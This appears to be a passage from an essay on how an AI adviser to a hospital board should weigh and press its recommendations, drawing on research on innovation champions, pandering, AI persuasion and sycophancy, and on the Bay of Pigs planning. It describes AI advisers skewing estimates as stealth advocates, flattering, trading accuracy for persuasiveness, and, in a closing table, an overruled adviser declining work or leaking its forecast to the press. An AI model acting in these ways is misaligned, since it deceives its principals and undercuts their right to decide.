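Two other studies examined whether champions bring in resources, which is what an adviser without a budget most needs to know. Alok Chakrabarti found that NASA innovations with a champion were more likely to receive further resources for marketing after technical tests. Stephen Markham and his colleagues found a similar effect in 213 projects at steel, chemical and packaged food firms. They followed each project from the first formal commitment of resources until the research department handed over the product.

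Markham's later paper, *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior* (2000), reports that champions find resources and protect their projects from termination, but are as likely to support low-performing projects as high-performing ones. So championing seems to do what the bottom row of the table requires, since it brings in money as well as approval. But a weak project that survives because of its champion may use up money that a better one needed.

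An AI adviser may not get the same results. Markham's champions worked in general management, marketing, production and customer service, where they could presumably call on colleagues and budgets. Rutten and colleagues describe ten innovative construction projects in which champions usually held senior posts. Markham also found in 1998 that neither cooperative nor confrontational tactics by champions made decision-makers more likely to provide resources. If champions succeed because of their position, an AI system that copies their persistence will have less effect.

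Rutten and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on 20 interviews about two Dutch building innovations. Champions' enthusiasm made other firms expect clients to adopt the product quickly, and those firms then invested. One participant recalled, "We all thought the adoption would go faster." Two cases can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that if an adviser wins resources by inflating a forecast, the people who provided those resources may be less willing to believe the next one.

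Champions may be prone to this kind of optimism. Reibenspiess, Drechsler and colleagues reviewed 85 articles for *Enabling Innovation Champions in Organizations*. Confidence, persistence and high expectations were among the traits mentioned most often, and there was little research on champions' negative traits.

Hospitals have tested champions more directly, usually by asking a staff member to promote a new practice to colleagues. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) found 35 quantitative studies that separated the effect of champions from that of other measures. *Understanding the Nurse Champion Concept and the Training Initiatives for Nurse Champions*, by some of the same researchers, gives the counts.

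| What the studies measured | Studies that linked champions to improvement |
|---|---|
| Whether the organisation took up the innovation | 5 of 7 |
| Whether health care staff used it | 8 of 17 |
| Whether patients did better | 3 of 6 |

Champions are fairly consistently linked to an organisation's decision to adopt something, and less consistently to what happens on the wards afterwards, which fits the difference between approval and execution. Counting studies is a crude method, because a small study counts as much as a large one, and Santos and colleagues say that the research does not yet establish cause. Most of the studies recorded only whether a champion was present, so they are also little help in deciding how hard anyone should push.

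### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke makes the best-known case for restraint. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles experts can take. A pure scientist does research without regard to its use, and a science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen the choice, much as a travel website shows all the flights without telling anyone where to go.

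Pielke calls open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert hides a preference behind apparently neutral science. An AI system that skewed its waiting-time estimates to favor the hospital merger would be a stealth advocate, even if it never recommended anything.

Pielke's *The Honest Broker* contrasts two kinds of decision. If a tornado is coming, people in a building agree that they want to survive, and need to know where it will strike. If they are debating abortion, more facts will not settle the debate. The hospital's problem contains both kinds. The adviser's judgement is valuable on whether the merger would shorten waits, which is a factual question. But the adviser has no special claim to decide how much inconvenience to surgical patients a shorter emergency wait would justify, because that is a question of values.

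Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, argued in American Scientist (2008) that the boundary between the two kinds of decision moves as knowledge grows, and that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the options. Her example is Britain's Warnock report of 1984, which recommended allowing research on human embryos only until they were 14 days old. The limit gave people with very different values a rule they could accept. She also thought advisers should be open about their uncertainty and the limits of their information.

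In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Bruce Smith doubted that the honest broker exists, comparing an adviser with no interests or prior values to a unicorn. He recalled asking two senior congressional staff members, one from each party, where they would turn first for scientific advice. Both chose their favourite lobbyist, because a lobbyist who misled them would lose their trust. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an open advocate with a reputation to protect can be a good source of information.

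A bare list of options also withholds the adviser's judgement. Suppose the adviser accurately tells the board what A and B are worth with full and half resources, but does not mention that full resources have only a 50 percent chance of arriving, which should decide the choice. A board that puts the chance at 80 percent will choose A, expecting 72 points, and will get 30 on average.

Pielke's concern is therefore a better reason to limit pressure than to withhold a recommendation. He also thinks committees make better honest brokers than individuals, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. A committee of ten copies of one AI model would have little of this advantage, since the copies would probably share the same blind spots.

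### How the wish to be accepted distorts advice

An adviser that cares about acceptance may stop giving honest advice even if it wants the best plan to win. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows this with a model in which the adviser knows the value of two projects and the decision-maker does not. The decision-maker can choose either project or keep an alternative of known value. Both parties prefer the more valuable project to the other. Their interests differ only because the adviser gains nothing from the alternative, and so wants the decision-maker to choose one of the projects.

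Che, Dessein and Kartik (2011) give a numerical example in their slides. Project 1's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 4/3, and project 2's anywhere between 0 and 1. When project 1 is better, it is worth 0.91 on average. Project 2 is better only about 22 percent of the time, and is then worth 0.78 on average.

If the alternative is worth 0.85, the decision-maker would accept an honest recommendation of project 1 but refuse one of project 2. The adviser knows this, so when project 2 is slightly better, it panders by recommending project 1, because a slightly worse project is better for the adviser than a refusal.

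The adviser can still convey some information by recommending project 2 only when it is much better, which makes the recommendation more believable. With an alternative worth 0.85, the adviser recommends project 2 only when it is worth more than 1.65 times as much as project 1, which happens about 6 percent of the time. The decision-maker accepts that recommendation about 61 percent of the time. If she always accepted it, the adviser would recommend project 2 even when it was only slightly better, and she would no longer want to accept. If the alternative is worth slightly more, even this limited communication fails.

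The table shows what the decision-maker receives on average under different arrangements when the alternative is worth 0.85.

| Arrangement | Average value to the decision-maker |
|---|---|
| She ignores the adviser and keeps the alternative | 0.85 |
| The adviser panders, as described above | 0.86 |
| She lets the adviser choose | 0.88 |
| The adviser honestly names the better project, and she keeps the alternative when it is project 2 | 0.90 |
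| The adviser honestly reports what each project is worth | 0.97 |

Pandering removes almost all the benefit of having an adviser. Che and colleagues prove that whenever pandering occurs, the decision-maker would do better to let the adviser decide. But she would gain most from an adviser that did not mind being refused and told her what each project was worth.

An AI system could be such an adviser, since it has no department to enlarge and no fee that depends on approval. It would lose this advantage if its training rewarded it for getting recommendations accepted. The board also has to believe the figures, which is easier if it can check some of them against past results.

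Pandering can also favour the riskier plan. In another example from Che and colleagues, project 1 is worth either 1 or 7, and project 2 either 4 or 6, with equal odds. Project 2 is worth more on average, 5 compared with 4. But an honest adviser recommends project 1 only when it is worth 7. If the adviser recommends project 2, the board learns only that project 1 is worth 1, and project 2 is still worth 5 on average. If the alternative is worth slightly more than 5, the board would reject project 2, so the adviser will pander towards the riskier project 1. Similarly, a board that likes bold plans may not welcome advice to choose the modest plan B.

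In the model, an adviser never gains by hiding a project. A recommendation is more convincing when the adviser chose the project over a strong alternative, so an adviser that favours project B should show the board how good project A could be.

*Corporate Champions of Early-Stage Project Proposals and the Institutionalisation of Organisational Inertia* (Bertels, Mithani and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar pattern in proposals by executive MBA students at 78 large organisations. Champions gave weaker support to proposals that were likely to meet resistance, which made those proposals even less likely to receive initial funding. The champions may have been pandering, or they may have judged correctly that a resisted project would fail. An adviser that drops a plan for either reason should tell the board which reason it was.

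### How persuasive AI systems are

AI systems can now persuade people better than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

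The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more factual claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

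Making an AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 17 models on 76,977 people. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to give the least accurate information, and training that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports from that research that 62 percent of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when a prompt told it to persuade with information, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.

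An AI adviser can be persuasive without being less accurate, since some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders. But if an adviser gives a board 40 reasons for a merger, the board will probably be persuaded partly by how many there are. The adviser could instead give only the few reasons that would change the decision if they were false, and check each one.

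Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In another of their experiments, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on new donations.

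These were single conversations with strangers, and a board that has voted for a plan has reasons to stick to it. But the fading still matters for a plan that needs money over a whole year, because persuasion may win the vote in September, but its effect may be almost gone by the budget review in spring. If an adviser presses at all, it should press for commitments the board can make on the day of the vote, such as transferring the money or signing the contracts.

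A convincing adviser may also fail to change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI chatbot, discussed it with another person, or did not discuss it. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI system did raise money, possibly because they had instructed it to.

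### Confidence and reliance

A board cannot easily correct for a persuasive adviser unless it learns how past advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliable assistants persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistants persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the reliable ones did no better.

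A hospital board is closer to the second situation. It may wait a year to learn whether a merger worked, and it never sees what would have happened under the other plan. A board's decision to follow a system's advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good.

Forceful wording makes people rely more on advice without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change. The more persuasive explanations also appeared to make it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones.

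Stating confidence as a number may work better than using a confident tone. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people decided better when a prediction came with a measure of its uncertainty. Jones and colleagues cite experiments with human advisers in which people relied more on those whose confidence matched their accuracy. If an adviser tells the board it is 60 percent sure, and is right about 60 percent of the time when it says so, the board can use that figure and later check it, which it can't do with "we strongly recommend."

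The AI systems in the debating experiments used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this difference did not reduce their persuasive advantage. Their advantage therefore did not come from confident language, and an adviser can sound measured and still overwhelm its reader. One remedy is for the adviser to say openly that it is arguing for a plan. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were less persuaded when they knew that a chatbot intended to persuade them.

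### Sycophancy

An AI system can also fail by not arguing for a plan at all. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with people or flatter them whatever the evidence. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated AI advisers as more sycophantic than human ones, though they also trusted the AI advisers more.

A sycophantic adviser gives the board less information than a pandering one. In the model by Che and colleagues, the pandering adviser still recommends the less promising-looking project when that project is far better, so its advice carries some information. A system that agrees with whatever the board thinks adds none, and may leave the board more confident in a mistake.

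Sycophancy can be hard to distinguish from championing. If the chair of the board already favours the merger, a sycophantic system may argue for it as vigorously as a champion would. Flattery can also help an adviser get its own way. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with changing people's answers.

The hospital can test for this by asking the system the same question several times, reversing the chair's supposed preference in some versions and leaving it out of others. The estimates of waiting times should stay the same. If they move towards whatever the chair is said to want, the board should give little weight to how strongly the system recommends the plan.

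### Matching the argument to the evidence

An adviser should weigh the evidence for the plan itself and the evidence that it will be carried out, and argue only as strongly as the weaker of the two allows. The adviser should also leave a margin for error. A beats B only above about 0.58, so if the adviser's estimate could be 0.1 too high, it should not press for A unless the estimate is above about 0.68. The table applies this rule to the two plans.

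| Is A clearly better with full resources? | Will the resources arrive? | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Probably, with an estimate above 0.68 | Urges the board to adopt A and answers objections |
| Yes | Doubtful, but the board could commit them now | Recommends B for the present, and urges the board to decide on the commitment before it chooses a plan |
| Yes | Doubtful, and nobody at the meeting can commit them | Recommends B and explains once what A could achieve |
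| Unclear | Either way | Sets out both plans with the range of estimates, and argues for finding out more |

The board's enthusiasm in the meeting is weak evidence that the resources will arrive, particularly if the adviser has just produced it.

In the last row, the adviser may still have reason to press the board to ask the surgeons whether they would reschedule their operations before it chooses a plan. In the earlier estimates, the expected wait was 5.38 hours with the hospital merger and 5.5 with the morning discharges, and there was an 80 percent chance that the surgeons would reschedule. If the board asks first and can rely on their answer, it can choose the merger if they agree and the morning discharges if they refuse, which lowers the expected wait to about 5.1 hours. Asking saves about 18 minutes compared with approving the merger straight away, while the two plans differ by only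 about seven minutes, so the adviser should argue most strongly for asking the surgeons first.

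## Stating conditions, and withdrawing support when they are not met

Even a firm commitment can fall through, so an adviser should decide in advance what it will do if that happens. It can attach execution conditions to its recommendation. An execution condition is a resource, a permission or an action by others without which the adviser no longer recommends the plan. The adviser also names a fallback plan, the option it will recommend if a condition is not met.

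The Bay of Pigs invasion shows what can happen without stated conditions. On 17 April 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles, armed and trained by the CIA, landed on the south coast of Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Allen Dulles directed the agency, and Richard Bissell, his deputy for covert operations, ran the project. The CIA commanded much of the operation, but it needed President John F. Kennedy's permission for air strikes, American pilots and any help from US forces.

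The planners came close to setting conditions in January 1961, before Kennedy took office. Vandenbroucke's *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* quotes a memorandum saying that the CIA, the Defense Department and a State Department bureau thought the landing might not overthrow Castro. These agencies assumed that nobody would launch it unless the government was ready to do everything else needed to guarantee success.

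Marine colonel Jack Hawkins, the project's paramilitary chief, was more specific and strongly recommended abandoning the operation if policy did not allow adequate air support (Kirkpatrick, 1961, *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*). That month the agency asked to start air strikes by dawn on the day before the landing, with every available aircraft. It also asked to use American contract pilots, an air base in the United States, and an airstrip and docks in Nicaragua. In the end it got only the Nicaraguan base, but the preparations continued.

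### From Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs

The first plan was to land near the town of Trinidad, close to the Escambray Mountains, where guerrillas had long hidden. Around 11 March, Kennedy rejected it as too conspicuous. He wanted a quiet landing at night that would look like the work of Cubans alone. The exiles also had to capture an airfield so their bombers could seem to fly from Cuban soil. The planners studied the coast for three days and chose the Bay of Pigs, which had a suitable airfield.

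The new site was about 80 miles from the mountains, across swamps that were often impassable. According to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy had told him in February that the CIA and the Defense Department expected the invaders, at worst, to reach the mountains. Kennedy still believed this after the landing site changed.

The planners knew better, but they probably never told him clearly. Dulles wrote in his private notes that the site had changed "without a full realization at the top" of how this affected the guerrilla option. In a later draft he claimed that the planners had made this clear, but Bissell, whom Vandenbroucke also quotes, admitted that they never had.

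Bissell's account of the fallback plan changed. In *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, written in January 1962, he said that the exiles were to try to reach the Escambray if they lost an established beachhead, and that this "might well have been feasible". In a later published reply to Vandenbroucke, which CIA director Casey (1985) sent to an acquaintance, Bissell wrote that the exiles would have had no possibility of getting there, and that the lack of a fallback plan was a basic fault in the planning.

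The plan needed an uprising, and the quiet landing also made one less likely. In a memorandum of 4 January, excerpted by the A-Mark Foundation, the CIA said the force would hold a small area until either a general uprising or open American intervention. Kennedy had ruled out intervention. Dulles wrote in his notes that Cubans would revolt only if they heard about the landing, so it needed as much "noise" as possible.

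### The cancelled air strike

Castro's aircraft could sink the exiles' ships as they unloaded. To hide the American role, the planners limited the exiles to 17 Cuban crews and old B-26 bombers of a kind that a private group might have bought. The planners therefore hoped to destroy Castro's aircraft on the ground.

On 15 April, eight B-26s disguised as planes flown by defectors from Castro's air force attacked three airfields. The disguise limited how many bombers could take part. According to Bissell, Cuba had 36 combat aircraft before the raid, about half of them fit to fly, and could send up only seven afterwards. Three of the seven were T-33 jets. The planners intended to destroy the rest in a second raid at dawn on 17 April.

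On the evening of 16 April, Kennedy told Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, to cancel the second raid unless there were overriding reasons to keep it. Dulles was away, so Rusk told Bissell and Dulles's deputy, General Charles Cabell, about the order and offered to let them telephone the president. They declined, and Rusk concluded that they did not think the raid was vital.

Hawkins and the project's chief, Jacob Esterline, certainly thought it was. Kirkpatrick says they had warned Bissell earlier that evening that cancelling it would lead to disaster. Another CIA record, cited in the notes to Cabell's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Central Intelligence Agency*, places the warning after the meeting with Rusk. Cabell answered that the agency had its "marching orders". In neither version did Cabell or Bissell take the warning to Kennedy before the landing.

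It was also too late to call off the landing. The planners had told Kennedy that he could divert the ships no later than noon on 16 April. The plan's most important condition could therefore still change after that deadline. The next morning Castro's aircraft sank a supply ship and drove the others away. The exiles ran out of ammunition and collapsed on 19 April, and Castro's forces killed or captured nearly all of them.

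It is less clear what Kennedy had understood about air cover. Dulles admitted in his notes that he had not made sure everyone knew air cover was an "absolute" requirement. In later drafts he was more defensive, writing first that the need should have been obvious and then that it was. In the reply that Casey forwarded, Bissell said that the CIA had repeatedly made the point at the White House but had not convinced everyone.

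Kennedy had also received an encouraging cable, which Hawkins sent from the exiles' base on 13 April. Hawkins wrote that stopping the force would be "a serious mistake" and did not repeat his January condition about air support.

The planners could write a rule for stopping when they wanted one. Official records printed with Lemnitzer (1961), *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, show that on 5 April military and CIA officials agreed to abort the operation if US forces had to protect the exiles' ships. This rule protected the secrecy of the American role, but the planners set no similar rule for losing control of the air.

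### What the planners expected Kennedy to do

Dulles explained the planners' silence in notes for an unpublished 1965 article. He wrote that they "never raised objections" when Kennedy insisted that the operation stay quiet and deniable, use no American combat forces and still set off a revolt. They feared that a discussion "might only harden the decision" against the action they needed, and they felt that in a crisis "any action required for success would be authorized".

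Vandenbroucke traces the planners' expectation to the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala, when President Eisenhower sent aircraft at the last minute to save a failing invasion. But a different president was now in office, and he announced on 12 April that the United States would not support an invasion.

Dulles was partly right, because some limits did loosen. Americans flew two of the bombers on the second day. On the third, navy jets were supposed to protect the bombers, but a misunderstanding about timing hampered this. By then the exiles could no longer get the ammunition they needed.

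The White House and the CIA had different unspoken fallbacks for the Bay of Pigs invasion. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) cites the historian Piero Gleijeses's finding that the White House expected the exiles to escape into the countryside, while the CIA assumed that Kennedy would send troops. Warner adds that Bissell probably also expected an assassin working for the CIA to kill Castro before the landing. A written fallback plan would have exposed the disagreement, because Kennedy would have had to approve the use of troops and the CIA would have had to explain how the exiles could escape.

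Dulles's notes are better evidence than his polished defence because they include admissions that hurt his case, though he wrote them four years after the event, when he was angry about new books that blamed him. Vandenbroucke suggests that the planners may even have hoped to force Kennedy to drop his limits. Bissell replied that many of them thought the limits might loosen in an emergency, but that there was never a hidden alternative plan. Even if Bissell was right, the planners had seen serious contradictions in the plan and chosen not to raise them.

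### Bissell's defence and the inspector general's criticism

Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, blamed the agency. He criticised its organisation and staffing, and said it should have given Kennedy formal written plans that stressed how vital the air strikes were. He wrote that as the restrictions accumulated, the planners should have told the president, "Here are the facts. The operation should be halted."

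Bissell answered him in the 1962 analysis, which Warner says Bissell's assistant Tracy Barnes drafted. He argued that the exiles lost because they lost control of the air. He blamed that on limits on bases, aircraft, crews and strikes, which several government departments had helped decide. He concluded that the United States should not support such an operation unless it had also decided to use whatever force success required. If that decision was too difficult, it should call the operation off unless the odds of success within the limits were very good.

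That is a sound execution condition, but Bissell didn't write it down until nine months after the invasion. Officials had already come close to it in January 1961, when they assumed that the government would do whatever success required. If Bissell believed it in April, he had good reason to tell Kennedy to either lift the limits or cancel the landing.

Another of Bissell's conclusions conflicts with it. He thought that if the limits stayed and the agency could not recruit enough Cubans, it should have assembled more American air crews "on its own responsibility", in the hope of getting permission to use them in an emergency. More crews might well have helped, because the Cuban crews were exhausted by the first evening. But this repeats the gamble in Dulles's notes. A reserve of crews would have been a sensible precaution if Kennedy had known about it, but without his knowledge the agency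 would have been preparing for a decision he had told it he did not intend to make.

Cancelling would have had drawbacks. In February a CIA paper had warned that dismantling the operation might cause "explosions in three or four countries in Central America", according to the A-Mark Foundation's chronology. Kennedy's assistant Arthur Schlesinger, in a memorandum of 5 April printed in the same collection as Lemnitzer's, expected cancelling to dishearten the exiles and raise Castro's prestige. He still thought the risks of going ahead were slightly greater, and he was reluctant to recommend something "simply because we have seemed to commit ourselves" to it.

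Kirkpatrick's report is one-sided, because he judged only the CIA. He did not examine whether Kennedy should have asked how each restriction would affect the plan. Warner finds the report rambling and thinks that neither it nor Bissell's defence engages with the other's arguments.

They also disagreed about whether a second air strike would have saved the exiles. Kirkpatrick doubted it, since by American estimates Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000. Bissell pointed out that nobody had tested the plan with control of the air. If Kirkpatrick was right, the planners should have withdrawn their support well before the ships sailed. Even if Bissell was right about the military plan, they should have withdrawn their support unless Kennedy guaranteed the second strike by noon on 16 April, so Kirkpatrick has the better case about the advice.

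### Why part of a plan can be worse than none

Restricting the Bay of Pigs operation to a quiet landing and fewer bombers helped to hide the American role. But removing one part of a plan can make the remaining parts harmful.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the general reason in their theory of the second best. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, it is generally no longer best to meet all the others. A standard example is a monopoly whose factory pollutes a river. Ideally, a government would tax the pollution and break up the monopoly. If it can't tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make things worse, because competing firms would produce more and pollute more.

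The theory also explains how plan A can be worth 100 with full resources and −40 with half. Suppose that plan A moves surgical beds into a new unit. Let *x* be the share of the beds that move and *y* the share of the new nurses who arrive, and suppose that the plan's value is

280*xy* − 80*x* − 100*x*²

Whether to move all the beds depends on how many nurses come. If all of them come, moving all the beds is the best choice and scores 100 points. If only half come, moving all the beds scores −40, and the best choice is to move only 30 percent of them, which scores 9.

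Plan B is worth 30 with half the resources, so it beats even the best reduced version of plan A. Once the adviser knows about the cut, it should withdraw A and recommend B. If it keeps supporting A in full and the board follows its advice, the result is 70 points worse.

A partial plan does not always do harm. Plan B, for instance, keeps 30 of its 50 points. But the theory implies that the adviser has to recalculate the value after each change, which is easy to neglect when the changes are small. The table shows what happens if the board cuts the resources by a tenth at a time and the hospital still moves every bed.

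| Share of resources | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 72 | 46 |
| 80% | 44 | 42 |
| 70% | 16 | 38 |
| 60% | −12 | 34 |
| 50% | −40 | 30 |

Each cut takes the same 28 points from A, so none stands out. But A is still slightly ahead after the second cut and far behind after the third. An adviser that asks only whether the plan can survive one more small cut may never notice that A has fallen behind.

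### Writing the conditions

For each execution condition, the adviser should name a threshold, the person who will confirm it and a deadline. It should also name the fallback plan and the date its support lapses.

Thresholds are difficult to set. In the reply that Casey forwarded, Bissell said the planners could not specify the level of air activity below which they should recommend cancelling, because the margin of error was too large. But a threshold does not have to be exact. The adviser can estimate where the fallback plan becomes better and add a margin.

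In the hospital example, if the wait under the merger rises evenly from four hours with all 14 nurses to seven with half of them, each missing nurse adds about 26 minutes. The wait with morning discharges is five and a half hours, so the merger is better only with at least 11 nurses. The adviser could set the threshold at 12.

A condition usually works better when it requires a result rather than an effort. Bissell conceded that even the second air strike could not have guaranteed that Castro's aircraft would be destroyed. Since he blamed the three jets for most of the serious damage, the planners could have required photographs showing that no jet was able to fly.

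The person who holds the resource should confirm it before the first step that is hard to reverse. If there is a 50% chance of full resources, a board that learns in time whether they are coming can average the 65 points worked out earlier. If it learns only after the old wards have closed, switching to B might be worth −10 points instead of 30, and the average would fall to 45.

Silence should not count as agreement here either. It did during the Bay of Pigs operation, when Bissell checked with Bundy shortly after noon on 16 April and let the landing proceed because there was no order to divert the ships.

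The table shows what an AI adviser might send the hospital's board on 1 June if the old wards are to close on 1 October.

| Condition | Threshold | Who confirms it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The full £2 million is in the new unit's budget | Finance director | 1 July |
| Surgeons | The surgeons have signed a schedule that covers 90 percent of planned operations | Medical director | 1 August |
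| Nurses | At least 12 have signed contracts to start by 1 October | Nursing director | 1 September |
| Start date | The board has confirmed 1 October | Chair of the board | 15 September |

The adviser stops supporting the merger whenever a condition misses its deadline, and withdraws support permanently on 15 September if any condition is still unmet. The fallback plan is the morning discharges.

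Suppose only nine nurses have signed by 1 September. The adviser could then write: "We recommended the merger on condition that at least 12 nurses signed by today. Only nine have signed, so we now expect an average wait of just over six hours, slightly longer than the current wait. We no longer recommend the merger. We recommend the morning discharges instead, with the nine nurses joining the existing wards. If three more sign by 15 September and the other conditions hold, we will recommend the merger again."

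People who have spent months on a plan may find it hard to write such a note. Kirkpatrick thought that haste and overwork had given the Cuban project too much momentum for a calm reappraisal, and that outsiders should have reviewed it. A hospital can get some of the benefit of outside review by giving a new copy of the AI system the current facts, without the earlier recommendation, and asking which plan is best now. The earlier advice would not influence the copy's answer, though the copy would share the system's blind spots.

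### Ultimatums and excuses

A condition can turn into an ultimatum. In 1961 the CIA told the Cuban exile leaders to agree on a chairman for their council or risk losing further support. The agency paid for their organisation, so it could carry out the threat. An adviser that sets a condition on a plan's execution should say which plan it will recommend if the nurses do not come, without making any threat. The board remains free to go ahead.

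An adviser could still use a condition to bargain by setting the threshold too high. If it demanded all 14 nurses, it might get more of them, but it would also have to oppose the merger if there were only 13, even though the merger would still be much better than the fallback. The board can guard against this by asking for the expected wait with 10, 12 and 14 nurses. The threshold should be close to the point where the fallback becomes better.

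Dulles was probably right that stating a plan's conditions can get it rejected. Kennedy might have cancelled the landing if he had known that the planners were counting on him to lift the limits he had set. But a decision-maker who rejects a plan after learning what it requires has used the advice properly.

Conditions can also give an adviser an excuse for bad advice. An adviser that lists enough of them can nearly always find one that failed. If each of ten independent conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will fail. The adviser should list only the conditions whose failure would change its recommendation. It should also say what it expects if they all hold, so that a bad result in that case counts against the advice.

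An adviser should be able to blame an unmet condition only if it named the condition before the decision and withdrew its support when the condition was not met. Dulles fails this test in his final draft, where he blames the White House for lacking the "determination to succeed", although he had never told Kennedy that the plan depended on it. Hawkins has a better claim, since he asked for adequate air support in January and warned against cancelling the second strike. But his cable of 13 April weakens that claim, because he still urged Kennedy to go ahead after the government had refused most of the air support the agency had asked for.

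## What the adviser does when it is overruled

Suppose the hospital's board will pay for only seven nurses, so the adviser has withdrawn its support for the merger and recommended the morning discharges. The board votes for the merger anyway. The adviser now expects an average wait of seven hours instead of five and a half.

| Choice | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Accept and help | Plans the ward moves as well as seven nurses allow |
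| Accept, with dissent on record | Does the same work, but first asks for its seven-hour forecast to go in the minutes |
| Ask for reconsideration | Comes back to the board when something changes, such as two of the seven nurses dropping out |
| Decline to take part | Tells the board that it will not draw up the schedule for closing the old wards |
| Resign | Gives up all its work for the hospital |
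| Go public | Sends its forecast to a newspaper or a patients' group |

### The right to be wrong

American scholars have debated these choices for decades, mostly in the case of generals and presidents. The political scientist Peter Feaver holds that elected leaders have a right to be wrong. A general may estimate a risk better than a president, but the president answers to the voters for how much risk the country takes. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treats officers as agents employed to carry out civilians' wishes. They can "work" as directed or "shirk", for example by delaying, leaking to the press or exaggerating the cost of an option they dislike.

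Leaders who overrule their officers may also turn out to be right. In January 2007 President George W. Bush ordered more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq, although his commander there had advised against a large increase. Violence later fell sharply, though historians dispute how much of the fall the troops caused. Feaver worked on the White House staff at the time, so he is not a neutral judge of that decision.

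A leader can hardly overrule advisers properly without having heard their objections. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), H. R. McMaster, then an army officer, faulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for not pressing their doubts on President Lyndon Johnson as he took the United States deeper into the Vietnam War. The Chiefs doubted that gradually increasing pressure on North Vietnam would work, and some expected the war to need several hundred thousand troops, but the interests of their own services divided them. McMaster also blamed Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who did not want to hear such advice.

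Many officers took McMaster's book as a call to resist civilians. The historian Richard Kohn, who had taught McMaster, replied that McMaster argued only that officers should give frank advice to their civilian superiors and honest answers to Congress. On that reading, McMaster and Feaver are compatible, since the officer speaks plainly before the decision and carries it out afterwards.

Eliot Cohen gives the leader more of the responsibility. *Supreme Command* (2002) describes how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion questioned their officers closely, even on technical matters, in what Cohen calls an "unequal dialogue". Both sides spoke bluntly, but only the leader could decide. Cohen chose four leaders who won their wars, so the book can't show how often close questioning fails. Churchill also pressed his admirals hard in 1915, but the Dardanelles plan still went ahead without an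 army.

The phrase "best military advice" became common among senior American officers. In *Why "Best Military Advice" Is Bad for the Military—and Worse for Civilians* (2018), Jim Golby and Mara Karlin argue that it presents advice as a finished product for civilians to accept or reject, when good strategy needs repeated discussion between officers and civilians. The phrase also makes a president who chooses otherwise seem to be ignoring the experts. An AI system that labels one plan "optimal" creates the same problems, particularly if the board does not know what the system was optimising.

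### Afghanistan in 2009

President Barack Obama's review of the war in Afghanistan shows how advice can become hard to refuse before the decision-maker has decided anything. General Stanley McChrystal took command there in June 2009, and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, asked him for an assessment. In his report of 30 August, McChrystal warned that without more resources the war would probably be lost. On 21 September, before Obama had decided on a strategy, the *Washington Post* published a leaked copy of the report, obtained by its reporter Bob Woodward.

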